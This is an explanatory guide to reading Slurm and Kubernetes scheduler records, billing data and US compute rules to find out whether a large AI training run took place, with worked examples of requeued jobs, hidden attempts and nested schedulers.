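# Scheduler records of large AI training runs: how to read them and what they prove

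## How schedulers run large training jobs

A job scheduler is a program that divides a computing cluster's machines among its users. A user submits a request stating the number of machines, the time needed and the program to run. The scheduler holds the request until suitable machines are free, starts the program on them, and releases them when the job ends. It can log who made the request, which machines it assigned, when the job started and stopped, and how it ended. Operators keep these logs for billing and for finding faults. The logs are also evidence about whether someone used the cluster to train a very large AI model.

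Training such a model occupies thousands of accelerators (chips for AI computation, such as GPUs) for weeks. The accelerators are in servers called nodes, typically eight to a node. A training run is the whole effort to train one model, and it may take many jobs, each of which is a single request to the scheduler with its own identifier.

### Why outsiders want the records

Some proposals for regulating AI would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, so they depend on someone being able to tell that a large run took place. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to verify who their customers are, keep records and report high-risk customers. They considered these companies well placed to do this because they already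 bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations. They left open whether the scheme should cover technology companies that train on their own machines.

A bill gives only a total per customer, however, so an investigator needs records of individual jobs to tell one huge run from a thousand small experiments. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of data covering about 4 million jobs on two Meta clusters, which had about 24,000 GPUs in total. Jobs on around 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of all jobs but used 12% of the GPU resources, so anyone looking for large runs in records like these must first filter out many smaller jobs.

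### From submission to the end of a job

Meta's clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler for Linux machines that has long been used in scientific supercomputing. Slurm's *Overview* lists three functions: giving users access to nodes for a period, starting and monitoring their work there, and managing the queue when several jobs compete for the same nodes. A central controller, slurmctld, keeps track of nodes and jobs. A smaller program on each node, slurmd, starts work and reports back. Administrators group the nodes into partitions, which behave like separate queues with their own limits on job size and running time. Accounting is an optional plugin, so a Slurm cluster can run while keeping little lasting history.

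A user submits a batch job to Slurm as a script, using the command sbatch. According to the manual page for Slurm's *sbatch*, the command exits as soon as the controller has received the script and assigned a job ID. The ID exists before any node has done any work, so by itself it is not evidence that anything ran. CoreWeave's *slurm job states*, a help page from a company that rents out GPU clusters, explains that a job requests resources and stays in the state PENDING until they are available.

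Slurm takes waiting jobs in order of priority, which at Meta depends partly on the job's age and its project's share of the cluster. When a job's turn comes and enough nodes are free, Slurm grants it an allocation, meaning a particular set of nodes and accelerators for a period. The job's state changes to RUNNING, and Slurm runs one copy of the script on the first node. The script then launches the training program on all the others.

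A job's final state records how it ended. Slurm's *Job State Codes* defines COMPLETED as an exit code of zero on all nodes, FAILED as a non-zero exit code or another failure condition, CANCELLED as a stop by a user or administrator, and TIMEOUT as reaching the time limit. A COMPLETED job may not have finished training, because a program that saves its work and exits cleanly on day six of a thirty-day run ends in the same state as one that has finished the model.

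### Why every accelerator has to start together

Most large-scale training is synchronous. Each accelerator, or each small group of them, works through its own portion of the training data and computes a gradient, a list of the changes to the model that would reduce its errors on that portion. The program then averages the gradients from all N groups,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

and every group applies the same average g before it begins the next step. If one gradient fails to arrive, the program cannot form the average and all the groups stop. Very large models add a second dependence, because the model itself is too big for one accelerator and a missing accelerator takes a piece of the model with it.

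Suppose a job requests 128 nodes with eight accelerators each, but only 120 nodes are free. The program has divided its work among 1,024 accelerators and cannot take a training step with 960. The scheduler can keep the job in the queue until eight more nodes are free, or it can allocate the 120 nodes immediately. If it allocates them immediately, the program starts, tries to connect to the missing 64 accelerators, and waits. If the other eight nodes take six hours to become free, the job uses up 5,760 accelerator-hours (accelerators multiplied by hours held) without doing any training. The scheduler would still show the 120 nodes as allocated for all six hours.

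Gang scheduling avoids this by starting all parts of a job together or not at all. In Slurm, a user who requests 128 nodes without giving a range sets both the minimum and the maximum to 128, so the job stays PENDING when only 120 are free. Slurm's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* explains that the default setup includes backfill, which starts lower-priority jobs wherever they will not delay the expected start of a higher-priority one. If the 128-node job is expected to start in six hours, a four-hour job can use some of the 120 free nodes in the meantime, but a ten-hour job normally cannot.

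Slurm's *Gang Scheduling* page uses the term to mean that two or more jobs share the same nodes and take turns running, by default for 30 seconds each. The word GANG in a Slurm configuration file refers to this time-sharing and does not indicate whether a job needed all its nodes at once.

Kubernetes, the other scheduler common in AI clusters, needs extra features to start the whole 128-node job at once. It is an open-source system for running containers (programs packaged with everything they need) across many machines, and is often used for services that run indefinitely, such as websites. The smallest unit it schedules is the pod, one or more containers that run together on one node. A training job becomes a set of pods, and the standard scheduler has traditionally placed pods one at a time, so 120 of them could occupy their nodes while eight wait in the queue. *KEP-4671*, a Kubernetes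 design proposal to fix this problem, notes that the result is either idle hardware or an application that fails when its communication times out. Developers had already built gang scheduling outside the standard scheduler at least four times. The proposal adds it to the standard scheduler through a PodGroup, a set of pods with a minimum number that must start together. Its example is a training job of 100 pods with one GPU each and a minimum of 100. If the scheduler cannot find room for all of them before a time limit, they release their resources for other work. The interface reached beta in Kubernetes 1.37.

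### One failed node stops the whole job

A large training job needs all its accelerators for the whole run. If one node in a 128-node job fails, the other 127 can do no useful work.

Slurm's controller marks a node as down if the node's slurmd daemon does not respond within a set interval (120 seconds in Slurm's published sample configuration). By default, Slurm then terminates the job's entire allocation, including the healthy nodes, and the job's state becomes NODE_FAIL. Meta also uses health checks that run every five minutes, according to Kokolis and colleagues. If a check finds a serious fault, such as a GPU that the node can no longer reach, the scheduler immediately removes the node and reschedules every job on it. A node with a milder fault stays in service until its current job ends.

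To limit the work lost in a failure, the training program periodically saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, to storage. Meta keeps checkpoints on storage that persists after a job ends. If the program saves one every hour and a node fails 50 minutes after the last, the run has to repeat 50 minutes of work on 1,024 accelerators, or about 853 accelerator-hours. When failures come at random moments, the average loss is half the interval between checkpoints, here 512 accelerator-hours, plus the time the program needs to restart.

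During recovery, the scheduler's role is to restart the job. Slurm can requeue the job, which means returning it to the waiting line under the same ID. Each uninterrupted execution under that ID is an attempt. A requeued script begins again from its first line, so the training program has to find and load the latest checkpoint. Otherwise the job loses its progress, as Sonoda (2022) described in *Restarting jobs*, a post to a Slurm mailing list about jobs that restarted automatically after the machines rebooted.

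ARC Admins (2019), in *Job exit with NODE_FAIL and resumed on another node with same ID*, posted the database rows of a requeued job at the University of Michigan. The job had run on one node for 450,382 seconds, about 5.2 days, when the node failed. A second row with the same job ID begins 121 seconds later on a different node, and its end time is zero because the job was still running. A separate query of the live job showed a restart count of 1. The administrators asked whether this was unusual, then found that their cluster had automatic requeueing switched on. A job that needs 128 nodes may wait much longer to restart than this single-node job did.

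Not every failure leaves such a pair of rows. Administrators can turn requeueing off for a cluster, and users can refuse it for a job. In Amazon's AWS documentation, *Scenario 2* describes a requeue after NODE_FAIL as normal when Amazon reclaims a discounted machine, unless the user has opted out. But in a May 2026 mailing-list thread, *Jobs canceling when nodes become unreachable*, a cluster operator complained that Slurm sometimes cancelled such jobs outright. Users can also tell Slurm to keep the allocation when a node fails, then restart the program themselves on the remaining nodes. The job's record may then show no interruption.

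### One run from first submission to completion

The table shows an invented run on a Slurm cluster, with the 128-node request from above and Meta's seven-day limit on jobs.

| Time | What happens | What Slurm can record |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | An engineer submits the script; 120 nodes are free | Job 5001, submission time, PENDING |
| Day 1, 15:00 | Eight more nodes come free and training starts | Start time, list of 128 nodes, RUNNING |
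| Day 4, 02:00 | The program saves a checkpoint | Nothing |
| Day 4, 02:50 | A node fails and Slurm ends the allocation | End time, NODE_FAIL |
| Day 4, 02:55 | Slurm requeues the job | Job 5001 again, PENDING |
| Day 4, 03:10 | The script starts again and loads the 02:00 checkpoint | New start time, new list of nodes, RUNNING |
| Day 11, 03:10 | The second attempt reaches the seven-day limit | End time, TIMEOUT |
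| Day 11, 09:30 | The engineer submits the same script again | Job 5348, submission time, PENDING |
| Day 11, 11:00 | Training resumes from the latest checkpoint | Start time, list of nodes, RUNNING |
| Day 16, 04:00 | The program finishes and exits | End time, COMPLETED |

The training run consists of two jobs and three attempts. The record of job 5348 alone shows 128 nodes running for just under five days and ending cleanly, but not the nine and a half days that came before. The checkpoint links jobs 5001 and 5348, and Slurm takes no part in saving or loading checkpoints. Some engineers also link the jobs in the scheduler by submitting the second in advance with an instruction to start only after the first has ended, but the engineer in the table did not.

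Time limits alone will split any run that lasts for weeks into several jobs. On Meta's clusters, Slurm may also preempt a job after two hours, stopping it to make room for one with higher priority. Kokolis and colleagues therefore measure performance over a "job run", which is one or more scheduler jobs that belong to the same logical piece of work. Their example is a language-model run of several weeks that preemptions and infrastructure failures have split into separate jobs.

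## Who holds the records and what to request

Whoever runs the scheduler holds the job records. In the sixteen-day run described above, a company that owned the machines but did not run Slurm would have had no record of the jobs or how they ended. An investigator therefore needs to find out who owned the machines, who operated the scheduler, and whether a second scheduler was running inside the first.

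### Four arrangements

Some developers train on their own cluster. Kokolis and colleagues could study Meta's jobs because Meta ran both the machines and Slurm. In such cases an investigator has only one organisation to ask, and it can hold everything from the purchase orders for the nodes to the exit state of each job. But nobody outside the company has a copy of the job records, so if an administrator deletes rows from the database, there may be nothing to check the remaining records against. Electricity use gives a rough outside check. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that data centers already meter their power, but that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

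Other developers rent bare-metal servers, whole machines on which the customer installs its own software, including the scheduler. The provider knows which servers it handed over, for how long, and which it repaired or replaced. If a customer had rented the cluster for the sixteen-day run, the provider would have billed for every node throughout, including the nodes that sat idle while job 5001 waited in the queue, and it might have a repair ticket from day 4. It would not know that jobs 5001 and 5348 existed. A customer that ran small experiments for those sixteen days could have produced the same bill and repair ticket.

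In a managed service, the provider runs Slurm's controller or the central programs of Kubernetes, and the tenant only submits jobs. Job names and states pass through the provider's machines, so the provider may have a copy. Whether it keeps one, and for how long, depends on the service and the contract. The CoreWeave and Amazon help pages cited earlier explain job states and requeueing to customers, which suggests that tenants can see how their own jobs ended. A managed Slurm cluster with accounting switched off may have no lasting job history.

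A tenant can also get a long allocation from one scheduler and start a second scheduler inside it. The outer scheduler then records a single job, and the inner scheduler has the records of the work.

| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What only the tenant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cluster | There is no outside provider | Everything: node lists, repairs, job names, attempts, exit states |
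| Rented bare-metal servers with the tenant's scheduler | Reservations, server lists, billing hours, hardware replacements | Job names, attempts, exit states |
| Slurm or Kubernetes managed by the provider | Reservations, node lists, billing hours, hardware replacements; job names, attempts and exit states if the service keeps them | Usually the training program's own logs and the contents of its checkpoints |
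| Second scheduler inside a long allocation, with the provider running the outer one | Billing hours, hardware replacements, and the outer job's name, node list, times and final state | Names, attempts and exit states of the inner jobs |

The table assumes that the party operating each piece of software holds its records, but individual services can differ. The entries for managed services are the least certain, so an investigator should confirm them with the provider for the service and period in question.

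### A scheduler inside an allocation

Engineers have ordinary reasons to run one scheduler inside another. If they hold the nodes in one long job, they do not have to queue again after each failure, and the inner scheduler can start the next piece of work immediately.

Suppose the outer job holds 128 nodes for 30 days. Its record shows 737,280 accelerator-hours and one uninterrupted attempt. The inner scheduler may have given all 1,024 accelerators to one training run throughout, or it may have run sixteen experiments at a time on 64 accelerators each and replaced them every day, for a total of 480 jobs. The outer record would be the same in both cases.

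The outer record can also omit failures. An inner job can crash and restart ten times while the outer job stays RUNNING, if the outer scheduler does not end the allocation when a node fails. A long outer job with no recorded failures is therefore not evidence that training ran without interruption.

An investigator who has both sets of records can check them against each other. Every node that an inner job used should appear in the outer job's node list, and the inner job should start and end within the outer job's times. The two schedulers number their jobs independently, so the same job ID can refer to unrelated work in each. Adding the accelerator-hours from both sets of records would count the same machines twice, giving a total of up to 1,474,560 in this example.

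If the tenant kept the inner scheduler's database on the allocated nodes, it may disappear when the outer job ends and the nodes pass to someone else. An investigator who learns of a nested scheduler while the outer job is still running should ask the tenant to copy that database immediately.

### What providers already collect

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what companies that rent out computing power record in the normal course of business. It draws on the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon, CoreWeave, Google and Microsoft, and on six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Practice may have changed since then.

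Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect customers' names and payment details, the hardware each customer requested, and the hours of use. Providers also measure power consumption and network traffic between nodes to keep their clusters working. Some record how busy each accelerator's cores and memory are. Providers do not normally inspect a customer's code, data or training settings. Heim and colleagues do not list job names, attempts or exit states among the data collected.

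A customer can give a false name or address, but Heim and colleagues judge that billing data on hardware and hours are very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. A customer can also change its program to disguise patterns in power use or network traffic, though this would probably slow the program down.

Heim and colleagues claim that providers can use such data to work out what type of work a customer is doing, such as large-scale training, and how much computation it used. They expect a frontier training run to stand out because it uses tens of thousands of accelerators fairly constantly, with regular communication between nodes and little internet traffic. They call detection "likely feasible", but acknowledge that it becomes harder when a customer tries to hide its activity.

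The claim about the amount of computation rests on simpler arithmetic. In its basic form, the estimate is

C = N × P × t × u,

where N is the number of accelerators, P is the peak number of operations each can perform per second, t is the time in seconds, and u is the share of that peak that the program achieves on average. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at a utilisation of 34%. Those figures imply a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip. A different chip, or a different number format on the same chip, changes P and so changes the answer in proportion.

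A provider usually knows N and t from its bills but has to assume u. The total is also only an upper limit on any single run, because the customer may have divided the machines among many jobs. Billing records are therefore better for ruling out a large run than for proving one. With the same peak speed, 1,024 accelerators running for sixteen days could perform at most about 9 × 10²³ operations, even at full utilisation. That is less than 1% of 10²⁶, which is enough to rule out a completed 10²⁶ run on those machines in that time without job records.

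However, the conclusion covers only one provider's machines. A developer could train a model partly with one company, save a checkpoint and continue with another. Because a customer may have enough machines for a reportable run but leave before reaching the threshold, Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track how fast a customer can compute as well as the total computation used. Ansari also considers billing data usable today, but notes that it does not combine records across providers or cover machines that a developer owns.

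Billing periods also limit what a provider can reconstruct. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill on-demand nodes in units from seconds to hours, and reserved nodes in units from days to months. A three-month reservation shows that the customer could use the nodes for three months, but not when it ran anything on them. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage, so an investigator should ask for an explanation of these methods along with the bill.

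### What US rules require of providers

US federal rules do not appear to require cloud providers to report large training runs as such. In 2023, Egan and Heim noted that US providers did not even have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI hardware. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would have required providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. It has separate sections on identifying customers, on foreign resellers and on reporting large training runs.

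The proposal created no immediate obligations, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*. Commerce had to issue a final rule first, and it appears to have neither done so nor formally withdrawn the proposal. The training reports stemmed from Executive Order 14110, which a later order revoked in January 2025. Ansari treats Executive Order 14110 as showing that reporting by cloud providers is feasible, which seems too strong if the reporting duty never took effect.

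A newer rule does bind some providers, for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends export controls on chips to data centers that rent out computing power. It took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies with a parent there. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

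The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips can compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. A customer from a covered country with 1,024 H100s would therefore exceed it. The limit applies to the capacity a customer can access, regardless of how long it trains. Operators must add up capacity across sites they have linked to work as one.

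To comply, suppliers and data centers have to learn more about their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center's customers come from the covered countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also applies to a customer that trains models for a company in one of those countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are and how they use the capacity. An investigator may therefore find better ownership records at overseas data centers than before, which is useful when the bill is in a reseller's name.

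The rule does not make job records a condition of the licence requirement, and its legal basis may be challenged. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority.

Neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 rule is aimed at an American-owned company that trains a model for itself on machines in the United States. To see that company's job records, an investigator would need its cooperation, a contractual right to inspect them, or legal compulsion. If the company rents those machines, the provider may be unable to supply the records, because it may never have held them.

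### The request list

The investigator should send separate requests to the tenant and the provider, so that the two sets of records can be checked against each other. Both requests should cover all of the tenant's accounts over the same dates, starting some weeks before the suspected run. If one scheduler ran inside another, the requests should cover both. They should also ask for the time zone of each log.

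- Accounting database: a full export of job records for all users, with every attempt kept as a separate row. A report that the tenant has already filtered by user, job name or final state may leave out parts of the run. For Kubernetes, the equivalent is any stored history of jobs, PodGroups and pods.
- Node events: the times at which each node went down, left service or returned, with the recorded reason. The provider should add its repair and replacement tickets and a list linking the tenant's node names to physical servers. Without that list, a replacement in the provider's files may be impossible to match with a failure in the tenant's.
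- Scheduler configuration: the settings in force during the period and the dates of any changes. These include time limits, requeueing, preemption and whether accounting was on.
- Audit logs: records of who submitted, changed or cancelled jobs, who altered the configuration, and who had permission to edit or delete the accounting data.
- Reservations: the provider's contracts and invoices, with the number and type of accelerators, the dates and the billing method. Slurm also uses the word "reservation" for nodes that an administrator sets aside for particular users, so the request should ask for both kinds.
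- Retention settings: how long each system keeps each type of record, when it last deleted any, and whether backups exist. This request should go out first, together with a request to suspend automatic deletion, because the other records may expire while the parties are still discussing access.

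## Reading Slurm accounting records

Slurm's controller passes job details to a separate program, slurmdbd, which writes them to a database. Some clusters use a plain log file instead. Operators read either one with the command sacct. The *sacct* manual page from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, lists more than 100 fields that the command can print. Most concern memory, disk and processor use, and fewer than twenty matter for recognising a training run.

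An investigator usually receives the output of sacct as a text file, with one row per record and one column per field. The operator's command options determine which jobs are in the file, so the investigator should also ask for the exact command.

### The job entry and its steps

Slurm stores one primary entry for each job and another for each of its steps. A step is a set of processes that Slurm starts inside the allocation, usually because the job's script calls srun. In the sixteen-day run described earlier, entry 5001 covers the whole job and all 128 nodes. Entry 5001.batch covers only the script and has a node count of 1, because the script runs on the first node. If the script starts the training program with srun, that program has the entry 5001.0.

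Step rows can show how a job divided its nodes. If step 5001.0 covers 128 nodes for almost the whole attempt, Slurm started one program across the entire allocation. Sixteen simultaneous steps of eight nodes each would suggest sixteen separate experiments, although the job's own row would look the same. NTasks is the number of processes Slurm started in a step. It might be 1,024, with one process per accelerator, or 128, if Slurm starts one launcher on each node and the launcher starts the other processes.

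These rows are more important with Slurm 26.05. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) describes an addition to that version that lets users queue many steps inside one allocation, so a job that holds 128 nodes for a week may contain a long series of small tasks.

The job row and the step rows describe the same machines, so adding them together counts accelerators more than once. The --allocations option limits the output to job rows, which is convenient for totals. But it also sets the usage statistics to zero, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the job did no work.

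### Who ran the job, and what it was

User is the login name of the person or program that submitted the job, and Account is the project it ran under. Several engineers may share a login, so User does not always identify one person.

JobName, SubmitLine and WorkDir give some idea of what a job did. The user chooses the job name, which may be "pretrain-a" or "test2". SubmitLine is the full command that submitted the job, including any options typed there, such as the number of nodes. WorkDir is the directory where the job ran its commands. These fields can help link jobs with different IDs, but none proves that the program trained a model.

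### How large it was, and when it ran

NNodes gives the number of nodes, NodeList gives their names, and AllocTRES lists the trackable resources (TRES) that Slurm assigned. In a value such as "cpu=24576,gres/gpu=1024,node=128", the middle item means 1,024 GPUs.

If a job never started, NNodes holds the number of nodes requested, so a job that a user cancelled in the queue can still appear with 128 nodes. AllocTRES is a better guide to what a job received because it should be blank for a job that is still waiting.

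Four fields give the job's times. Submit is when the job was submitted, and Eligible is when it could first have run, for example after a user released a hold on it. Start and End are when the attempt began and ended. The standard format omits the time zone from these times.

A database repair can make a long attempt appear to have lasted no time. SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual page for Slurm's account administration command, describes "runaway" jobs, which are orphaned entries that never received an end time. Slurm's built-in repair sets the end time to the latest of the job's submit, eligible and start times and, by default, sets the state to COMPLETED. A 128-node attempt that ran for two days would then be recorded as completed with a duration of zero. An investigator who filters out very short jobs should therefore keep those with many nodes.

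### How it ended

The `State` field holds the job's latest state. The table lists the states that can mark the end of an attempt and the fields to read with them.

| State | What happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| COMPLETED | All processes ended with an exit code of zero | Elapsed, because the training run may be unfinished |
| FAILED | The job ended with a non-zero exit code or another failure | ExitCode |
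| CANCELLED | A user or administrator stopped the job | Start, because the job may never have run |
| TIMEOUT | The job reached its time limit | Timelimit |
| PREEMPTED | Slurm stopped the job to make room for another | Later rows with the same job ID |
| NODE_FAIL | One or more of the job's nodes failed | FailedNode and the node-event records |
| REQUEUED | The job went back into the queue | Later rows with the same job ID |
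| OUT_OF_MEMORY | The job ran out of memory | The step rows |
| DEADLINE | The job reached its deadline | The deadline in SubmitLine, if the user set it there |
| BOOT_FAIL | The job could not launch, typically because of faulty hardware | NodeList and the node-event records |

ExitCode has two numbers separated by a colon. The first is the exit code of the job's script, and the second is the signal that ended the process, if any. FailedNode is the node whose failure stopped the job.

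A search for non-zero exit codes may miss some node failures. According to SchedMD's *Changes in 24.11.7*, Slurm version 24.11.0 began setting the exit code to 1 when a job ends in NODE_FAIL. Records from earlier versions may show NODE_FAIL with an exit code of zero, so searching by state is safer.

### The default output hides earlier attempts

When several records share a job ID, sacct normally displays only the most recent. *Node used for job not reflected in sacct* (Jeschonek, 2023), a support request to SchedMD, describes such a case. A node's log showed that the node had launched part of a job, but sacct did not list the node in its output for that job.

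Ben Roberts of SchedMD suspected a requeue and reproduced the effect with a small job, number 8573. The job started on node10. He requeued it by hand and marked node10 as down, so Slurm restarted the job on node11. The default output contained only the second row below. When he added the option --duplicates, both rows appeared.

| Job ID | State | Node |
|---|---|---|
| 8573 | REQUEUED | node10 |
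| 8573 | COMPLETED | node11 |

In the sixteen-day run, the default output for job 5001 would show only the second attempt, which reached its seven-day limit. It would omit the first attempt, which held 1,024 accelerators for 59 hours and 50 minutes, or about 61,000 accelerator-hours (26% of the job's total). The visible row would also have a later submission time, because Slurm resets Submit when it requeues a job. The original time is in the first attempt's row.

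The state recorded for an earlier attempt depends on what stopped it. Roberts's job shows REQUEUED because he requeued it himself, while the University of Michigan job described earlier shows NODE_FAIL for its run on the first node. A search for REQUEUED alone would have missed the Michigan job. Exporting everything with --duplicates and looking for repeated job IDs is more reliable. Records created when a job changes size, marked RESIZING, appear even without --duplicates.

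Some or all of the interval between two attempts may be a delay built into Slurm rather than a wait for free nodes. SchedMD's *Slurm BoF SC25*, slides from a 2025 user meeting, says that Slurm by default waits 120 seconds before it considers a requeued job again. This probably accounts for the 121 seconds between the two attempts at Michigan. Version 25.11 added an "expedited requeue" that can shorten the interval. SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11* describes jobs requeued this way as eligible to restart immediately, with the highest priority in the system, while Slurm keeps other work off their previous nodes. An administrator has to enable the feature, and users have to request it for each job.

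Even `--duplicates` may not recover every attempt. Slurm 24.11.1 fixed a bug that merged the entries of a requeued job when all its nodes failed at once, and SchedMD's *Changes in Slurm 23.11.11* lists the same fix for the 23.11 series. A power cut that stopped all 128 nodes could trigger the bug on an unpatched cluster. The investigator should ask which Slurm version was running at the time and compare the job's rows with the node events.

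### SLUID, OriginalSLUID and Restarts

One job ID can cover several attempts at a job, and Slurm eventually reuses the number for unrelated jobs. According to Jacobsen's slides, numbering starts over once it reaches 67,043,328. That would take around 15 years at the job rate of Meta's two clusters, so reuse is unlikely within one investigation unless an administrator has set a lower maximum.

Newer versions of Slurm give each attempt at a job its own identifier, the SLUID ("Slurm Lexicographically-sortable Unique ID"). A job gets a new SLUID whenever Slurm requeues, restarts or resizes it, and Slurm never reuses one. Jacobsen gives the example s8FXJCCS3F9Z00.

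OriginalSLUID stays the same when a job changes size, so it can connect the records of a resized job, but it changes when Slurm requeues the job. The two attempts of job 5001 would have different values in both fields, and only the job ID would connect them.

An export from an older cluster may have neither a SLUID nor an OriginalSLUID column, because SchedMD introduced the SLUID in stages. In version 24.11, the SLUID replaced an internal database number to make the controller more responsive when jobs are requeued (SchedMD 2024). Version 26.05, announced on 26 May 2026 (Garey 2026), added support for the SLUID in all of Slurm's command-line tools and a SLUID field in the JSON output of sacct (SchedMD, *Changes in 26.05.0rc1*). OriginalSLUID was probably in use by then, because SchedMD lists a correction in 26.05.0 to how sacct displays steps under a job's original SLUID.

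The Restarts field counts how many times Slurm has requeued or restarted a job. For years, this count was available only while the job was in Slurm's active list. In *retrieve the jobs restarted?* (2018), Henry reported that a live query on a French research cluster showed a restart count of 2, but that he could find no such field in sacct. The --duplicates option gave him too much output to use with thousands of jobs.

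Four years later, in *Record Restart Count in Database*, Edmon (2022) asked SchedMD on behalf of Harvard University to store the restart count. SchedMD's Jason Booth suggested counting the duplicate records instead. Edmon objected that this was a lot of work for one number, but Booth closed the request in December 2022 without promising a new field.

SchedMD's manual page of November 2026 does list Restarts, so the company added it during the intervening four years. The page gives no version number, and neither the release notes for 25.11 nor the list of changes for 26.05 appears to mention the addition. An investigator can find out whether a particular cluster has the field by having the operator run sacct --helpformat, which prints the available fields. Where Restarts exists, investigators can use it to check the number of duplicate rows. If a job has a restart count of 3 but only two rows,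 at least one attempt is probably missing.

### Other ways an export can leave jobs out

The sacct command searches only from midnight to the present unless the operator specifies a start date, a job number or a state. If the operator specifies a state but no dates, the command returns only jobs in that state at the time of the query.

By default, sacct shows ordinary users only their own jobs, and a privacy setting can prevent them from seeing anyone else's. The administrator account, root, sees all users' jobs. Sacct also defaults to covering only the cluster where it runs, unless that cluster belongs to a federation, a group of clusters that schedule jobs together.

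A job can be missing even from an administrator's export. In a mailing-list post, *'sacct -a' missing running jobs 'held' by user*, an operator described running jobs that disappeared from a query for all users after their owner put them on hold, then reappeared when the operator queried them by job ID. A possible reason is that sacct, according to SchedMD's manual, normally shows only jobs with an eligible time but drops this condition when given a job ID.

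With the --truncate option, sacct prints the start of the requested period as the start time of any job that began earlier. Many jobs with exactly the same start time, at the start of that period, are a sign that the operator used this option.

For the sixteen-day run, if day 1 was 1 September 2026, an administrator could run:

```
sacct --allusers --allclusters --duplicates --array \
  --starttime=2026-08-01 --endtime=2026-10-01 \
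  --format=ALL --parsable2
```

The --array option gives each member of a job array (a batch of similar jobs submitted together) its own row, and --parsable2 separates the columns with a vertical bar. The command leaves out --allocations, so the step rows remain. SchedMD warns against running sacct in a loop because too many requests can overload slurmdbd, so one large export is better than thousands of single-job queries.

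### Settings that decide what Slurm stores

AllocTRES includes processors, memory and nodes by default, but it includes GPUs only if the administrator has added them to the setting AccountingStorageTRES, so an export without GPU counts can come from a cluster with many GPUs. The command sacctmgr can list the resources a cluster tracks. If the administrator has given a resource the flag no_consume, its allocation prints as zero.

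When GPU counts are missing, the investigator can multiply the number of nodes by the number of accelerators in each. This assumes that the job had every accelerator on those nodes. The investigator can confirm this if the Exclusive field, which SchedMD added to the database in Slurm 26.05, has the value NODE. That value means Slurm gave the job all processors and GPUs on its nodes.

A second setting, AccountingStoreFlags, controls the most revealing material:

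- job_script stores the batch script, which may name the training program, its settings file and the location of its checkpoints.
- job_env stores the environment variables, which are named values that the program can read when it starts.
- job_comment and job_extra store free-text notes attached to the job.

None of these flags is on by default, so the Comment field can be empty even if the user wrote a comment. An ordinary export also omits scripts and environment variables, which the operator has to request for specific job IDs with --batch-script and --env-vars. An investigator can use the main export to pick out the large jobs and then ask for their scripts.

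Usage figures depend on another set of plugins. sacct can print zero when a plugin or the operating system does not supply a measurement, so a zero in the memory, processor or ConsumedEnergy columns may mean only that Slurm had no data. ConsumedEnergy gives a job's energy use in joules, and it reflects the job's real consumption only when the job did not share its nodes.

### Purging and archives

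Administrators can set an age limit for each type of record in slurmdbd's configuration file. PurgeJobAfter applies to jobs, PurgeStepAfter to steps and PurgeEventAfter to node events. If a limit is absent, slurmdbd keeps that type of record indefinitely. Because the limits are separate, slurmdbd can keep a job's row after deleting its steps, which hold the evidence of how the job divided its nodes.

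Before version 26.05, Slurm kept a job's stored script for as long as it kept the job's record. Nielsen, who manages computing systems at the Technical University of Denmark, explained on a Slurm mailing list that stored scripts and environments had accumulated without limit and could slow the database. Version 26.05 added two settings, PurgeJobScriptAfter and PurgeJobEnvAfter, that delete them separately. He advised administrators to start with a limit of 2,000 days and lower it gradually. If a job row has no script, Slurm may never have stored one or may have since deleted it. The configuration files for the period should show which is more likely.

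Purged records may survive in archive files. Slurmdbd can write old records to these files before deleting them, and an administrator can also create one with the command `sacctmgr archive dump`. The command `sacctmgr archive load` reads a file back into a database. An investigator should ask for the archive files and load them into a separate copy of the database to avoid altering the original.

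Archives can also have gaps. In *We are pleased to announce the availability of Slurm versions 25.11.6*, Garey (2026) reported a fix for a fault, introduced in 25.11.4, that could produce a message saying Slurm had found records but archived none. If a cluster ran an affected version, the investigator should check that its archives cover that period.

### Node events

Slurm also stores records about nodes, which an administrator can print with `sacctmgr show event`. By default, each row gives the cluster, the node's name, the event's start and end, the node's state, the reason and the user who caused it. The default period begins at midnight on the previous day, so the administrator has to add a start date or the option `All_Time` to see older events.

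These records can be used to check job failures. If job 5001 ended in NODE_FAIL at 02:50 and FailedNode contains gpu057, there should be an event for gpu057 that begins at about the same time. The event's reason needs careful reading because an administrator can type anything in that field. Roberts, for example, entered "test" when he marked node10 as down for his demonstration.

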